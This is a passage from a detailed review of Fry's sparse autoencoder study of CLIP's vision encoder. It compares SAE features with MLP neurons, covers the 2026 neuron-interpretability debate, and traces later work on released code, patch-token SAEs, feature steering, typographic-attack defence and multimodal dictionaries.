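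Some similarity will occur by chance, so Fry did the same with random vectors, whose highest similarities were between 0.08 and 0.14. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√1024 ≈ 0.031. ViT-Large has 4,096 neurons in each MLP, and the largest of 4,096 random draws is usually about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. We would therefore expect a highest similarity of about 3.5 × 0.031 ≈ 0.11, which is the middle of Fry's range.

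About half the features had a cosine similarity above 0.14 with at least one neuron, while only one or two random vectors in a hundred should. Many features therefore have some connection to particular neurons, usually fewer than five each. But the count doesn't show that the connection is strong, because Fry's threshold for calling a feature "neuron aligned" is low. At a cosine similarity of 0.14, a neuron's direction accounts for only 0.14² ≈ 2% of the feature direction's squared length. A copy of a neuron would have a similarity near 1.

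Fry thought the result was perhaps unsurprising, since roughly half the information in the residual stream after an MLP might come from that MLP. But half of the features is not the same as half of the information, so the match could be a coincidence. Fry was surprised that the features showed no alignment with the MLPs in earlier layers, because those layers add to the same residual stream. One possible reason is that much of the class token's information arrives through attention, which transforms what it copies from the patches. An earlier neuron's output on a patch token could then point in a different direction by the time it reaches the class token.

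Fry also looked at the top-activating images for each MLP neuron. The neurons all appeared polysemantic, typically combining three or four unrelated things, and were much harder to interpret than the SAE features. Fry knew which images came from neurons, which may have influenced this judgement.

### Are neurons really so hard to interpret?

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the assumption that neurons are too polysemantic to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata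 now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

Someone who sorts photos by subject to interpret Fry's neurons could easily miss a shape the photos share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, keeping the network size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. But the original network's late layers were hard to interpret, and Fry studied CLIP as OpenAI had trained it, so the results for the improved InceptionV1 don't show that CLIP's neurons are equally clear.

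Most of the other evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the estimate includes.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron helped produce "John" both when the answer was the fourth Gospel's author and when it was John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron's contribution is the same. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Fry's grids show only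 what activates a neuron, so they would miss this kind of consistency in its output. A similar study of CLIP would examine how each neuron changes the match between an image and different captions.

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, though some are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in roughly the top or bottom 3%, which is still a far wider range than Fry's 16 photos cover.

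Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, and loss rose only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open language models with the same limit on added loss. Within each of the four families of standard (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A person explaining one output of a larger model would therefore have more neurons to interpret, even if each was clear. CLIP's image encoder is about the size of the smallest Gemma 3 model, so if the pattern carried over to vision, the encoder might need more than a third of its neurons for each token. Fry's SAE describes the class token with 26 features, though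 less accurately.

Cammarata's essay did not persuade other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

For CLIP, a fairer comparison would show people the top images from randomly chosen MLP neurons and from SAE features outside the cluster, without revealing which were which. Even if the neurons did well, they would not describe everything the SAE describes, because the class token also contains information that attention has moved from the patches. An SAE on the residual stream can find features in that information too.

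## What was released, and how did later work use or change it?

Fry released a web app called SAE Explorer with the post. Visitors can play the guessing game, look up any feature by its number, and see how closely it matches CLIP's neurons. The app partly makes up for the post's hand-picked examples, since readers can look at features Fry didn't choose. Fry also uploaded a recorded talk, already slightly outdated at the time, that mostly goes through interesting features.

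The post did not link to the training code. Louka Ewington-Pitsos found what looked like the right GitHub repository, mats_sae_training_for_ViTs, and linked to it in a comment for others who wanted to replicate the work. Fry did not announce a download of the trained weights. Anyone can therefore train a similar SAE, but they can examine the original only while the app is online. The demo for a later CLIP project is down, according to a notice on its code page, dynamical-inference's *PatchSAE*.

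### Was it the first?

Fry's claim to be first covered both vision models and multimodal systems. For vision models in general, this is too broad. Ten months earlier, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, had listed SAEs among the ways to extract concepts from image classifiers. They treated all of these methods as dictionary learning, which approximates a table of activations A as

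A ≈ UVᵀ

where V holds the concept directions and U records how much of each concept every image contains. The methods differ in the restrictions they place on U and V. Clustering allows only one concept per image, for instance, while an SAE computes U with a neural network and allows up to K concepts.

One of the paper's figures shows concepts for the "rabbit" class in ResNet50, a convolutional network, and its caption refers to an SAE described in the appendix. But the paper's main measurements cover only three older methods, and the concept extraction it describes works on one class at a time. For espresso, it picks out concepts like foam, latte art and the cup's handle. A feature for Italy would be hard to find this way, because such a feature connects photos from many classes.

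Sparse descriptions of CLIP's output also existed before Fry's post. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, wrote each image embedding as a weighted sum of text embeddings, with no negative weights and most of them zero. Their vocabulary contained 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in LAION-400M captions. They recommended about 10 to 30 concepts per image, close to the average of 26 features in Fry's SAE. Every SpLiCE concept has a name from the start, but the method can't discover concepts outside its vocabulary.

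Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether CLIP represents a combination of things roughly as a sum, which SAEs assume too. They placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even mix, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation, at least at CLIP's output, though the sum misses a good deal.

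Fry's experiment seems to have been new in training an SAE on the residual stream inside CLIP's image encoder, using all of ImageNet's classes together and no list of concepts. Rao and colleagues, working at the same time, used CLIP's final output instead.

### Who used the code?

The best-documented descendant of Fry's code is *saev*, an Ohio State University package that began as a fork of his repository. dynamical-inference lists Fry's repository among PatchSAE's reference implementations, along with Bloom's SAELens. In *CLIP-Scope*, which presents eight SAEs for another CLIP model, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal say that some of their code is "ripped directly" from Fry. Ewington-Pitsos is the reader who had posted the link to Fry's repository.

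These projects also released more than Fry did. CLIP-Scope includes trained weights and an installable package, and *Inference*, OSU NLP Group's guide to using saev, links to downloadable trained SAEs. Researchers can now study CLIP features without first spending a week training an SAE.

### Did more data help?

Fry saw training on a larger and more varied set of images as the most important next step. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Gytis Daujotas (2024) first trained an SAE on ImageNet, using the final image embeddings of a larger CLIP model. A follow-up by Daujotas used 5 million images from LAION-2B, a collection of captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP-Scope used 4.5 million images from the same collection, but with all 257 tokens from each.

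| | Fry | Daujotas, first SAE | Daujotas, follow-up | CLIP-Scope, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | class token, late layer | final embedding | final embedding | all tokens |
| Images | about 1 million, ImageNet | 1.4 million, ImageNet | 5 million, LAION-2B | 4.5 million, LAION-2B |
| Features | 65,536 | 163,840 | 81,920 | 65,536 |
| L0 | 26 | not published | about 60 | 32 (fixed) |
| Explained variance | 86% | 88% | 65% | 68% |
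| Dead features | 0 | about 65% | about 26% | 0 |

Explained variance fell when Daujotas switched to LAION, probably because its images are more varied and harder to compress. This fits Fry's suspicion that ImageNet makes CLIP's activations look simpler than they are, but the follow-up also had half as many features, so the drop can't be attributed to the dataset alone. A reader of the first post also pointed out that explained variance means little without L0, the number of active features, since an SAE can reconstruct almost anything if enough features are active.

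Fry also attributed the ultra-low density cluster to ImageNet. CLIP-Scope partly tests this explanation. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal ran 500,000 LAION images through each SAE and recorded 2,048 of its features on the class token. Even with these varied images, only 16% of the recorded features at layer 22 were active on ten or more images. The dictionary is the same size as Fry's (the release gives an expansion factor of 16, but 65,536 / 1,024 is 64). Some of the rarely active features may describe patches instead, since the class token made up only one in 257 of the training vectors. Repeating Fry's recipe on class tokens from LAION would settle whether ImageNet caused the cluster, as long as the researcher also checked whether the rare features pointed in the same direction.

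### Other layers and patch tokens

Fry also wanted to train on patch tokens at every layer. CLIP-Scope covers eight layers, from 2 to 22, with 1.2 billion training tokens for each SAE. To compare layers, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal showed GPT-4o the nine top-activating images for each of two features, then asked it which feature a new image belonged to. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time at layer 11, 91% at layer 20 and 86% at layer 22, compared with 50% for random guessing.

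This is better evidence than a hand-picked grid, because the researchers took the first 100 sufficiently active features in each SAE and tested images outside the top nine. But most random pairs of features have little in common, so even a vague feature could pass the test. The announcement of *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders* suggests layer 20 as a reasonable alternative to layer 22, which is more commonly used, but disclaims a high degree of rigour.

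Patch tokens can also show where in a photo a concept appears, which Fry's class-token SAE could not do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use PatchSAE to find concepts such as shapes, colours and objects and locate them in particular patches. They use it to study what happens to these concepts when someone adapts CLIP to a specific task.

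Fry had hoped to add patch-token SAEs to Sonia Joseph's Prisma toolkit, which gives researchers a common way to read and alter activations in different vision transformers. Prisma now includes more than 80 trained SAEs. Joseph, whom Fry had thanked for advice, then led *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, which compares the class token with the patch tokens in CLIP-B/32.

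Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features on a typical patch token, compared with 20 to 50 on a text token in Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs. The class token has few active features in the early layers and many more around layers 6 and 7 of 12, as it gathers information from the patches. The researchers took the gap between patches and text as a sign that vision and language models process information differently. That may be true, but the number of active features also depends on the sparsity penalty and on how accurately the SAE reconstructs its input, so a fair comparison would hold accuracy constant.

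Both projects found that the centre of the picture is harder to represent. Joseph's group saw more active features there, and CLIP-Scope, which always allows 32 features, had larger errors. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so most of the detail is probably there.

### Does changing a feature change the output?

Fry's photo grids show what activates a feature, but not whether CLIP uses it. Steering tests this by setting a feature's activation by hand and observing what happens to the output.

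Daujotas tested what individual features do using Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that can turn a CLIP embedding back into an image. Daujotas added one feature at a time to the embedding of a standard picture. For example, adding the feature for three of something produced several copies of the subject. A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen features clearly showed the intended change. However, Daujotas set each feature to 7.5 times its highest natural activation, so the results show its effect in an extreme case rather than in an ordinary photo.

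Daujotas also had Gemini, Google's language model, write a description of each feature from its top images and its generated picture. The reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 descriptions as good or great, which is some progress toward the automatic descriptions Fry wanted. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still attributes the slow progress of SAEs in vision to the difficulty of labelling visual concepts.

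*saev* tested how features affect classification. An SAE with 24,576 features, trained on a CLIP model, had one for blue feathers. Turning it down on a photo of a blue jay changed a classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Another SAE, trained on DINOv2, had a feature for sand. When this was suppressed, a model that labels each part of a picture relabelled the sand as earth or water, and its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often such edits work.

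The same developers found a CLIP feature that responded to accidents in both photos and cartoons, but no single DINOv2 feature that did. They also found features for particular countries in CLIP but not in DINOv2. Since DINOv2 was trained without captions, this difference supports the idea that Fry's features for France and Italy come from CLIP's captions. The evidence is limited because an SAE can miss a concept that the model represents.

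Joseph and colleagues measured steering on a larger scale. They gave CLIP a list of 5,000 words and recorded the probability pᵥ that it assigned to each word v for an image. They then set one feature to a very high value on every patch and recorded the new probability p̃ᵥ. A feature's steerability is

S = the average over images of Σᵥ (p̃ᵥ − pᵥ)²

If steering moves nearly all the probability onto n words equally, S is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. The researchers' threshold of 0.10 therefore selects features that favour fewer than about ten words. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 moved all the probability onto one word, as a "dragon" feature did. An "apache" feature spread it over helicopter-related words, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

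A meaningful feature can score low if the list lacks the right word, which could easily happen with Doctor Who, or if the feature only has an effect together with others. A feature can also score high without being monosemantic, because it could promote two unrelated words.

The paper also reports that steering SAE features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering neurons reached about 50. Both figures come from a quarter of the available directions, which is about 12,000 features but only 192 neurons. The average neuron therefore reached more words than the average feature. The SAE did better here because it provides many more directions to steer.

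CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to make CLIP misclassify it. Joseph's group found 495 features that responded to such writing, about 1% of the dictionary, and switched them off. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence did better on two of the three sets, but the two methods together matched or beat either one alone.

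On the water-bird photos that Rao's group had also used, switching off background features helped more when the researchers accepted lower accuracy elsewhere. When they chose features to raise overall accuracy too, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 22.4% to at most 24.6%, and switching off features in the last two layers, where Fry had looked for features, did not change it. When they let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%, switching off features in layer 5 raised the worst group's accuracy to 36.6%.

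Fry also co-authored a project that applied SAEs to chest X-rays. The team built radiology reports by joining the text descriptions of the active features, and used a diffusion model to show which part of the X-ray each sentence came from. They reported accuracy competitive with that of much larger medical models.

Fry also wanted to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches its answer. The residual replacement model, presented at NeurIPS 2025, does this for vision transformers by replacing the original computations with SAE features in the residual stream. Researchers can then look for a small set of connected features that accounts for an output. This requires SAEs at many layers, so Fry's single SAE was not enough.

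### How multimodal are the features?

The SAE received activations only from CLIP's image encoder, although the title of Fry's post refers to multimodal interpretability. Text doesn't pass through that encoder, so this SAE can't be used to check directly whether the Italy feature also responds to the word "Italy" in a caption. That check requires an SAE on the space where CLIP compares images and captions.

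Researchers who trained such SAEs found that a feature usually responded to images or to text, but not both. For instance, one feature might represent dogs in pictures and another might represent dogs in captions. *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders* calls this a "split dictionary". Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, describe "bridges" that connect single-modality concepts across images and text.

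The shape of CLIP's embedding space may explain part of this. Bhalla and colleagues found that image and text embeddings form two separate cones. Two images tend to have a clearly positive cosine similarity, while an image and a caption tend to have one nearer zero. An SAE can then reduce its reconstruction error by learning separate directions for each cone. SpLiCE partly avoids this by subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average concept embedding from every text embedding.

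*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) instead changes how the SAE learns, so that an image and a caption with the same meaning get similar sets of active features. A group-sparse penalty can encourage this by charging for the two together. In its usual form, with fᵢ for feature i's activation on the image and gᵢ for its activation on the caption, the penalty is

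λ Σᵢ √(fᵢ² + gᵢ²)

Suppose the image and the caption each need one feature with an activation of 1. The sum is √2 ≈ 1.41 if they use the same feature and 2 if they use different ones. An ordinary L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't encourage the SAE to share features. A good dictionary should still keep some image-only features. For example, Fry found a feature for chromatic aberration, which people rarely mention in captions.

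*Sparse CLIP* (2026) makes CLIP's own embeddings sparse during training, so no SAE is needed afterwards. CLIP compares an image with a caption by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If most entries are zero, only those that are nonzero in both vectors contribute. The contrastive loss therefore favors giving an image and its caption the same nonzero entries. The researchers report features that respond to both images and text, and performance competitive with ordinary CLIP. They also used the features to steer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

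However, training a new CLIP is expensive and can't explain the models people already use. Bhalla and colleagues had raised the same objection to an earlier architecture with a built-in sparse dictionary. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* retrains only the connection that passes image tokens to a language model, so that the language model's existing SAE can reconstruct them. Researchers can then interpret an image using features that already have text labels, but they may lose visual details that have no counterpart in the text dictionary.
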